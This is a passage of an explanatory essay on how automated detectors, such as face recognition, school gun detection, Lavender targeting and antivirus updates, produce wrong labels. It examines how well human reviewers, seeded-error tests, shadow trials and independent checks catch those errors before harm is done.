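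The plate search was weak evidence, since a man can travel in someone else's car. The manager's remark was much stronger, because few people regularly eat at a restaurant five hours from home. Police could also have tried to identify the customer. The ACLU believes that the customer ordered through the restaurant's app, which would have linked him to a payment method, phone number or email address. It also believes that nobody asked for the records.

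The same sheriff's office that ran Dillon's search later arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over the sale of a stolen car in Jacksonville. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), the software had labelled him an 85% match, and investigators then showed a line-up to the witness and the witness's brother. Time cards showed Richardson was at work 400 miles away. He spent 86 days in jail and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

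An investigator who is convinced by a match can also explain away evidence against it. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes the arrest of Jason Killinger in Nevada after a casino's face recognition system matched him to a man banned from the premises. Killinger carried a valid driving licence in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that someone inside the licensing agency might have helped him get it. A detective later watched video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

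Nobody seems to know how often that system is wrong. The casino's security director testified that about 10% of its alerts were false, while a former guard said the figure was near 50% and described false alerts with similarity scores of 100%. The casino could have measured the share of false alerts by checking a random sample.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a police reform group, counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face match. She gave the figure to Fox News, and the website Attack of the Fanboy summarised the Fox report. The ACLU had counted 15 in July and 14 in April.

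These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody has published the number of arrests that followed a face match. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1.6% of 1,000 arrests but 0.016% of 100,000. In 2022 at least 196 agencies had access to the Florida database alone, and each could count searches, leads or arrests in its own way.

The count of 16 is also a minimum. A case becomes known only if the accused finds out that police used face recognition and somebody then publicises it. Detectives may describe the search vaguely or leave it out, and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says some deliberately avoid making notes about it. Cases can also take years to become public. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Many arrests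 from the past few years may be missing from the count.

An error rate alone wouldn't show whether face search has made wrongful arrests more common. Witnesses also lead police to innocent people when no software is involved, so a fair comparison would need the rate of wrongful arrests in similar cases without a face search.

### The case for face search as a source of leads

Police defend face search as a way to find a name when they have only a picture. The illustration above gives reasonable support for this. The search cut 38.5 million photos to about 39 close matches, and the culprit was among them about four times in five. Each candidate had only a 2% chance of being the right one, but an investigator could check where each had been without arresting anybody. This helps a great deal when a serious crime has no other leads.

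The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office called face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and said no one should assume it decided Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters has said that if anyone offered him a face match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, he would throw them out of his office. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that such failures usually involve human error as well as technology.

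This defence is right about what the tool can do, but it depends on investigators doing the checks. Dillon's and Richardson's arrests both followed searches by Waters's own office. Jacksonville Beach police already had a rule that results are "strictly investigative leads". According to the ACLU, the rule did not specify what evidence an officer must find before seeking a warrant, how to build a line-up after a search, or what to tell the judge. An officer could treat a line-up as the required investigation and believe he had complied.

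### Detroit's rules and the Kentucky ruling

In June 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. Police also need independent, reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold such a line-up. The second rule matters more because a witness who picks a lookalike may then remember that person as the culprit, and evidence found later can't undo that. Indiana has a rule like the first one. By the ACLU's count, at least twenty jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition altogether.

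Courts have not treated contaminated line-ups as strictly. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search matched her and the victim picked her from a line-up. In August 2025, a judge dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who sought the warrant (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). The judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, and that the officer had not immediately known of anything that would rule her out. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

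In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky took a firmer view of an arrest made without a line-up. A man had tried to cash a suspicious cheque in Florence in August 2024, and a camera recorded his face. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a detailed article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, recounts the allegations. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran the image through face recognition, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer decided, for reasons not in the record, that both belonged to Osorio. He told the court that he had found the mugshot with "investigative tools" and compared it with the video. Osorio lived in Nebraska and was at work there at the time. He spent about two weeks in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

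Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit to go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity because no earlier case had ruled out relying on face recognition alone. Meredith replied that some violations are too obvious to need a precedent. He compared the detective's alleged conduct to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, about passers-by and then seeking a warrant for the one it picked. He accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but thought that trusting either without question was much the same mistake.

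The ruling is narrow. At this stage a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true, and Meredith noted that later evidence could still entitle Kilmer to immunity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The decision also rested partly on what he allegedly hid from the court that issued the warrant, and it doesn't bind judges elsewhere. Most importantly, it concerns an uncorroborated match. In Dillon's case, police can point to the manager's pick from a line-up, and a court will have to decide whether that counts as corroboration. If it does, police could satisfy the Kentucky standard with a procedure that adds very little information.

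### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, labelled a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched him, as Sottile mentions in her report on Lipps.

At least two groups of people had looked at the image before the police were called. Omnilert, the company that supplies the software, said its reviewers had judged that the object looked like a gun and had sent the alert to the school district's safety team within seconds. That team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal didn't realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station for support.

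Omnilert expressed regret but said that the process had "functioned as intended". The county police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had. Omnilert's claim is fair for the software, which was meant to flag possible guns for people to review. It doesn't hold for the whole process, because the reviewers reached the right answer and armed officers came anyway. As with the analyst's note about the school in Minab, somebody had recorded the correct information, but it didn't reach the person who acted.

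The system let the principal, who could call the police, receive the alert before the safety team's decision. Anyone who missed the cancellation would reasonably act as if the danger were real. If the principal had received nothing until the safety team confirmed a weapon, a lost message would have meant no police response. That design would be safer for a student with a crisp packet but much more dangerous if someone had a gun.

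Real guns are rare in most schools, so most alerts will be false. A confirmation that takes seconds would prevent many needless armed responses, though it would briefly delay the response to a real gun. A district could reduce the harm from that delay by telling the principal at once to move students away from the area, and calling armed officers only after the safety team had confirmed the gun.

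## What human reviewers catch and miss

At Kenwood High School, the safety team recognised the crisp packet, and the process failed only afterwards. Many laws and procedures require a person to approve a label and assume that the person will notice when it is wrong, as the team did. The protection this gives depends on the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of a detector's wrong labels that the reviewer stops.

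### The catch rate and the agreement rate

If a detector makes E errors and the reviewer's catch rate is C, then

errors left after review = E × (1 − C)

Suppose a detector produces 1,000 positive labels, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong labels leaves 10 errors, and one who catches 30% leaves 35. A reviewer who rejects every label catches all 50 errors, so the catch rate has to be read together with the share of right labels that the reviewer also rejects.

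Most systems don't record the share of wrong labels that reviewers catch, because nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong. They can easily record how often reviewers agree with the machine, but the agreement rate is a poor substitute.

| Reviewer | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels rejected | Agreement | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 50 labels at random | about 47 | about 3 | 95% | about 5% |
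| Rejects exactly the wrong labels | 0 | 50 | 95% | 100% |

The last two reviewers agree with the machine equally often, although one is useless and the other is perfect. A high agreement rate can show that a reviewer misses errors, but not that they catch them. Someone who approves 99% of these labels has rejected at most 10, so they can have caught at most 20% of the wrong ones.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight. Several of them warn that a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Frequent agreement is a sensible warning sign, but an agency could pass this test with the reviewer in the second row.

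### Planting known errors

An operator can measure the catch rate by seeding, which means planting labels known to be wrong among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer stops. If reviewers stop 30 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 87%. (The operator has to withdraw any planted label that gets through before somebody acts on it.)

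*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a study of chest X-ray reading, shows how to seed errors in an experiment. Each participant saw 18 correct AI recommendations and 6 wrong ones, in random order within blocks. The wrong ones were designed to be plausible enough to need checking, and participants weren't told how many there were.

Human reviewers can miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

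Planting errors to test reviewers shows only how well they catch the kinds of error planted. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested machine reviewers rather than people, using 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information, so together they would have caught everything in a test that used only inserted mistakes.

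### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category suggested by what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave them reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

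| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column slightly understates the catch rate, because a reader could reject the wrong category and then choose another wrong one. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how often the same readers would have been right without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The simulated AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

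A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the mark and only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience probably protects readers to some extent, but the mammogram results suggest that this protection is unreliable.

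In the largest of these experiments, reported by Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each judged ten patients and rated their concern about each one from 0 to 10. Every case included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI assistance varied across each participant's cases, which could come with a prediction of an emergency, notes pointing to relevant data, both or neither.

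According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. Good performance meant more concern for emergencies than for other patients. If the measure was the gap between the two, it could fall by more than 100% when a large enough error led participants to worry most about the wrong patients. The notes had little effect even when they contradicted the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

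*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. Plain warnings may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples, and concludes that warnings reduce the bias people pick up from a faulty AI. It is unclear whether warnings still work after months of mostly correct labels.

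### Reviews that helped

Reviewers sometimes catch a machine's mistakes, as the radiologists in the MASAI trial did. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer who was at the appointment or can replay the recording can check the note against what was said.

The best evidence from public decisions comes from a technical fault in a statistical model used by the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced the model in 2016 to score each reported family from 1 to 20. Call workers decide whether to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation if the model's score for the risk of a child's removal from home is 18 or more. For more than a year, faulty database queries fed the model wrong values,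 often zeros, so staff sometimes saw incorrect scores.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions in 11,802 cases from before and after the model's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of all families flagged at the top level, and 57% of those flagged there by mistake. They therefore stopped 43% of the wrong flags, a little better than the 34% they would have stopped by refusing the same share of flags at random.

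Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low, which is the more serious error for a child in danger. When the score shown was a middling 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and 15% of those in the second.

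De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the staff heard the call, could open the original records and had done the job before the model existed. The records would often have exposed this fault, because they showed the history the model had read as zero. An error the model made with correct data might have been harder to spot.

Software can also help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt claims before a court rules against someone who hasn't responded. With it, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and the time they spent on each legal requirement fell by more than a quarter. The tool cited evidence for its answers, so reviewers could look at a document instead of trusting a score.

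Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025), helps explain the mixed record. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either. This is a problem for oversight rules, since agencies usually adopt a detector because it outperforms their staff. A reviewer who is worse overall can still be useful if they know something the detector doesn't.

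### People miss what they rarely see

A more accurate detector makes fewer errors, and reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

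When a person reviews a detector's labels, wrong labels are the rare targets. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of wrong labels when half of all labels are wrong, but 80% of them when only 1% of all labels are wrong.

| | Half the labels wrong | 1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Errors left after review | 1,000 | 80 |
| Errors left if the catch rate had stayed at 80% | 1,000 | 20 |

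The better detector is still much safer overall. But an agency that tested its reviewers on a balanced set of cases would expect 20 errors to get through, when 80 would. Planting errors too often also makes an agency overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch, because frequent errors keep them alert. At one planted error per 100 cases, the agency would need 4,000 cases to collect the 40 planted errors in the earlier example.

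Nearly all alerts from a gun detector in a school are false, so reviewers rarely see a real gun. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare (the prevalence effect), which makes a reviewer more likely to dismiss an alert for a real gun.

People seem to miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "no" and do so too quickly. Their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of images and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

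People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and they also produced more false alarms. In a simulation of breast screening, planting targets worked no better than having two people screen.

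Changing which cases reviewers see may help them catch more errors than asking them to concentrate. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If a detector passes on only its doubtful cases, a larger share of the cases reviewers see will be wrong, and they should catch a higher proportion of the errors among them, but no one will review the errors the detector made with confidence. Seeing a larger share of errors can also shift reviewers' own thresholds without their noticing, a concern that *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises about AI that sorts mammograms by risk.

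### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Reviewers also need time to check labels. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system trained to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. The +972 article, *'Lavender'*, reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that officers had sweeping approval to use its lists without thoroughly checking why someone was on them.

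In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the target was male. They did this even though the army knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. The Conversation describes another system that alerted the military when a labelled person came home, often to his family. A wrong label could therefore lead to the deaths of several people who had never been labelled.

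If 10% of 37,000 labels were wrong, about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. Checking that a target is male catches a wrong label only when the person marked is a woman or a girl. If one in five wrong labels were of this kind (an invented share), the check caught 20% of the errors and left about 2,960. Spending longer on the check would not have caught more, because confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is a militant.

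Reviewing all 37,000 labels at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each, enough to read some of the underlying intelligence, would take 18,500 hours, or about 115 people working full-time for a month. That is a lot of analysts, but an army at war could possibly supply them. The obstacle may have been partly attitude. According to AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024), a man whom +972 identified as the commander of Israel's intelligence unit 8200 described human approval of targets as a "human bottleneck" in a 2021 book.

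The army disputes this account. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage, reports that the army denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before a strike. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists.

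The reporting relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, and little has come out since to confirm or refute their account of the checks. Their account is consistent with the claim that people make the key decisions, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds has still made the decision. Checking a sample of approved labels against the full intelligence would show how many errors the reviewers let through.

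### How the design of a review changes the catch rate

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the automated label can't simply copy it. Green considers this approach promising and cites experiments in which people did better when asked for a preliminary decision. It also makes agreement between the reviewer and the label informative, because the reviewer decided independently. However, someone has to examine every case in full, which removes much of the saving in labour.

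A label can still sway reviewers after they have made their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed their own mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a category because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. An operator could keep the reviewer's first verdict on record and send disagreements to someone else.

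A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60% of wrong labels, together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. Now suppose half of the wrong labels are easy to spot, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching one, while the other half are hard, and the chance is 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they catch 99% of the easy ones and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses the more optimistic assumption, that errors are nearly unrelated, for a person and an AI checking for hazards. If they catch 80% and 60% of hazards, both miss only 8% under that assumption.

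One reviewer with different evidence can therefore be more useful than several who look at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar result in theory, showing that the gain from combining a person and an AI depends on both how much their information overlaps and how good the AI is. The call workers in Allegheny County had information from the phone call that was not available to the model.

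Reviewers also need the authority to refuse a flag. The call workers had it, though they needed a supervisor's approval to refuse a top-level flag but not to accept one. For an irreversible act, the extra step would make more sense on acceptance. But authority alone achieves little. American judges can depart from risk scores, and Green cites evidence that they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release.

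Caseload limits how much a reviewer can catch. A reviewer with six hours a day can look at 1,080 cases for 20 seconds each or 72 cases for five minutes each. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a short financial report is worth checking. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. That assumes the check always finds the error. If it found only one in three, the chance would have to be above 13.5%. The loss from a missed error is so much larger with an operation or a missile strike that even a long check is worthwhile at a very low error rate. Limiting caseload ensures that cases get this check before anyone acts on them only if unreviewed labels lead to no action.

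### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written one of these designs into law. Article 14(5) of its AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. One example is searching for a face from surveillance footage. Under the article, as quoted by Blue Note Logic, nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it.

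"Separately" is the most valuable word in the rule, because a second person who only countersigns adds almost nothing. But the rule doesn't require either person to use evidence other than the two faces, so both can make the same mistake and still comply.

The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the fields where a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. An October 2022 draft, reported on by Biometric Update, widened the exception during the negotiations.

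The duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Do oversight rules mainly shift blame?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight do harm even when agencies obey them. People can't reliably perform this oversight, he writes, so the rules make faulty systems look safe enough to adopt. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the end of the process, who had little say in the design.

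One of Green's examples is the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The companies behind the face search blamed the police for misusing it. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and said that face recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective because they chose to use such a system. He also cites a study of live face recognition in London, where officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

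The argument about blame is convincing, because an agency can advertise a detector as better than its staff and then, after a mistake, say the staff were supposed to correct it. Omnilert and Fargo's lawyers both defended their side by pointing to what other people should have done.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad. De-Arteaga and colleagues found staff who corrected many wrong scores, and Green acknowledges their study but gives it little weight. Much of his evidence concerns predictions about what a defendant will do if released, where a reviewer has no fact to check. A detection label can usually be checked against a fact, such as whether the animal is a cat or whether the woman was in North Dakota that day. Reviewers of detection labels therefore have a better chance of catching errors, if they have the means to check. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that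 blind trust in machines has mostly appeared in tasks of this kind, so reviewers who can check a label may still not do so.

Green would keep the reviewers, but he proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before it starts. For a detector whose labels lead to irreversible actions, that evidence could include reviewers' catch rate on seeded errors, measured at a realistic error rate and with the time per case they will actually have. If that catch rate is 30%, the officials who approve the system will know that seven in ten wrong labels will get past the reviewer, and they would find it much harder to blame the reviewer for one of them.

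## Safeguards between the label and the act

If reviewers catch only three of every ten wrong labels, other safeguards have to stop the remaining seven or limit the harm they do. An operator can test a detector before letting its labels trigger actions, require a second kind of evidence, choose an action that can be undone, or limit how many actions are taken before someone reviews them. All of these safeguards let some true targets go or delay action against them.

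### Shadow mode and staged arming

Testing a detector in shadow mode, where its labels trigger no action, can reveal failures before they do harm. *The silent trial* describes such a test for a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have a blockage. The model's AUC had been 0.90 in development. On new patients it was 0.50, no better than guessing, because the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. The doctors treating the infants couldn't see the predictions, so the failure harmed nobody. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

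A longer test, at the Manzana wind farm in California, evaluated IdentiFlight, a camera system that uses machine learning to recognise eagles and stop turbines before the birds reach them. For a year from June 2018, the system only recorded the stops it would have ordered. For *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023), biologists identified the birds without seeing the system's labels. The system correctly labelled 77% of the eagle images and 85% of the others. But of the 6,289 stop orders the biologists could check, only 850 were for eagles, a PPV of 13.5%. Most of the rest were for ravens, which an earlier winter survey had found to be more than 140 times as common as golden eagles in the region's deserts. A trial therefore has to count the acts that the labels would have triggered, as well as the labels themselves.

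The system changed four times during the year. Duerr and colleagues' counts give these error rates:

| Period | Eagle images missed | Other images labelled as eagles |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules based on features such as size and colour | 9% | 15% |
| Neural network added | 31% | 4% |
| Lens seals failed | 35% | 9% |
| Seals replaced, rules could overrule the network | 16% | 23% |
| Network upgraded, overruling removed | 10% | 16% |

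The final version was no better than the first. The first two software changes each reduced one kind of error and increased the other, and the last reduced both. An operator who armed the system after any of these updates on the strength of the earlier error rates would have been wrong about both. (The biologists worked from the system's own pictures and counted anything doubtful as a non-eagle, so some of the "wrong" labels may have been right.)

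Before letting a detector trigger irreversible actions, an operator needs to know how many non-targets of each vulnerable kind it has been tested on, how many of them it would have acted against, and how many known targets it missed. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also calls for checks on subgroups of patients and for stress tests with difficult images, such as scans spoiled by metal implants. Practice varies widely, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare.

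The length of the trial limits how long the operator can safely arm the device afterwards. Suppose v non-targets pass each night, and s nights in shadow mode produce no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate is below 3/(v × s). Over t armed nights the device meets v × t non-targets, so the expected number of wrong acts is at most

v × t × 3/(v × s) = 3t/s

The number of passing animals cancels out of the calculation. The armed period can be no longer than a third of the error-free trial if the expected number of wrong kills is to stay below one. A year without errors would justify four armed months. If those months also pass without errors, and somebody would have noticed a wrong kill, the record covers 16 months and the next armed period can last a little over five months.

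A shadow-mode trial has to start over at a new site or after a software update. The Felixer's results showed how much look-alikes differ from forest to forest, and the infant kidney model failed when the patients changed. Shadow mode also can't show how animals respond to the act itself. Duerr and colleagues note that real stops might have differed from the recorded ones, because birds may react to a slowing turbine. Every target also goes free during the trial, and a small population of native animals may not withstand another year of predation by cats.

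### Checks that fail together

A confirmation step helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the detector's. Suppose three checks each let through 5% of wrong cases, and the action goes ahead only if a case passes all three. If the checks fail independently, 0.0125% of wrong cases get through (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If all three fail on the same cases, such as birds that look like eagles in certain light, the second and third checks stop nothing and the share stays at 5%.

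Most real checks are only partly independent of one another. In the table, some of the wrongly labeled cases that pass a given check do so for a reason that would get them past every check, and the rest pass by chance, independently of the other checks.

| Share of passes with a common cause | Wrong cases that pass all three | Out of 10,000 wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | about 1 |
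| One in ten | 0.51% | 51 |
| Half | 2.5% | 250 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

If even one miss in ten has a cause common to all the checks, about 40 times as many wrong cases get through as multiplying the miss rates predicts. An operator should therefore run all the checks on the same known wrong cases and count how many pass every one. A few hundred cases are enough to reveal a strong common cause, since 400 would give about 20 passes if the checks always failed together and almost certainly none if they were independent. Confirming the 0.0125% figure would take about 24,000 cases with no passes.

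Repeated looks by one sensor, such as the Multi-trap's three identifications, remove only errors that change between looks, like a blur. IdentiFlight uses two methods, a neural network and a comparison of measurements such as wingspan with a table, but both depend on the same cameras, so a dirty lens can mislead both. Amniocentesis is a better check on a prenatal blood test because the laboratory examines cells from the fetus instead of DNA from the placenta.

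Likewise, if five officers each check a target against the same database and its entry is wrong, all five will approve it, so their approvals count as one check. This is why several reviews of the Minab site could all leave the school's old classification in place. A recent satellite image would have provided a second check. Two checks are not very independent, and the second adds little, if it is easy to think of a single mistake that would make both wrong.

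Extra checks also reject true targets. If three independent checks each pass 95% of true targets and 5% of wrong cases, requiring all three to agree passes only 86% of true targets, so the operator loses about one in seven. Requiring any two to agree passes 99.3% of true targets but also 0.7% of wrong cases, nearly 60 times as many as requiring all three. The two-of-three rule would therefore suit an act with minor consequences much better than a lethal one.

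### Acts that can be undone

An operator who can't make the label more certain can often choose a less final action. In the earlier example, a right poisoning had a benefit of 10 and a wrong one did 100 in harm, so the label had to be at least 90.9% certain. Suppose catching a cat in a cage trap has a benefit of only 8, because somebody has to visit the trap, and catching any other animal does 5 in harm, because it spends a night in the cage. The required probability falls to 5/13, or about 38%. A label with a 53% chance of being right, like the Felixer's on its standard setting, would then justify trapping but not a poison that killed everything it hit.

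Live trapping also allows the label to be confirmed, because the ranger who opens the cage sees the animal. But capture is reversible only while the animal is alive and well, so somebody has to visit the trap often, and automatic devices are meant to save that labour.

#### The McAfee update

Quarantining a suspicious file instead of erasing it is the same kind of substitute. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update to its virus definitions, a list that its software used to recognise viruses. The software was not a machine learning system. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, warned that the update wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to work, as malicious on some computers running Windows XP. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that affected computers either restarted repeatedly or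 lost their network connection.

Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* told users that if the software had quarantined the file, they could restore it after installing a correction from McAfee. They had to install the correction first because the faulty definitions could flag the restored file again. Prince's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* gives McAfee's instructions, which began with starting each computer in safe mode. A machine without a network connection couldn't download the correction. In comments on DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, one administrator reported about 100 machines stuck restarting. Another said that the update had disabled the computers of almost all of 600 users and that somebody had to go to each machine.

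Quarantine preserved the file but did not protect the work that depended on it. It is a good substitute for deletion when the file is a holiday photo, but a poor one when the computer cannot run without the file. One administrator responded by excluding svchost.exe from scanning. A list of files that the software must never touch would have prevented the failure, but a real virus could avoid detection by infecting a file on that list.

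#### A father's account

Suspending an account instead of deleting it works as a safeguard only if the suspension lasts until somebody has settled whether the label was right. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* describes the case of Mark, a Californian who took intimate photos of his sick toddler for a doctor. Google's software flagged them as child abuse. The photos were new, so they could not have matched a list of known images, and the flag must have come from a machine-learning classifier that judges unfamiliar ones.

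*Google Account Deleted Due to CSAM False Positive*, a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes a New York Times article reporting that Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the photos. Google rejected his appeal within days without further explanation. The police investigated for nearly ten months and found no crime. Google still deleted the account, and Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, as well as his phone plan. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* adds that the same thing happened to a second father, and that neither man got his account back.

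Human moderators had agreed with the software in both cases, but they were judging the same pictures, which did not show the facts that cleared the fathers. Gizmodo quoted the law professor Kate Klonick as saying that it is difficult to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it. The police investigation was a real check on the label, but its result did not change the outcome.

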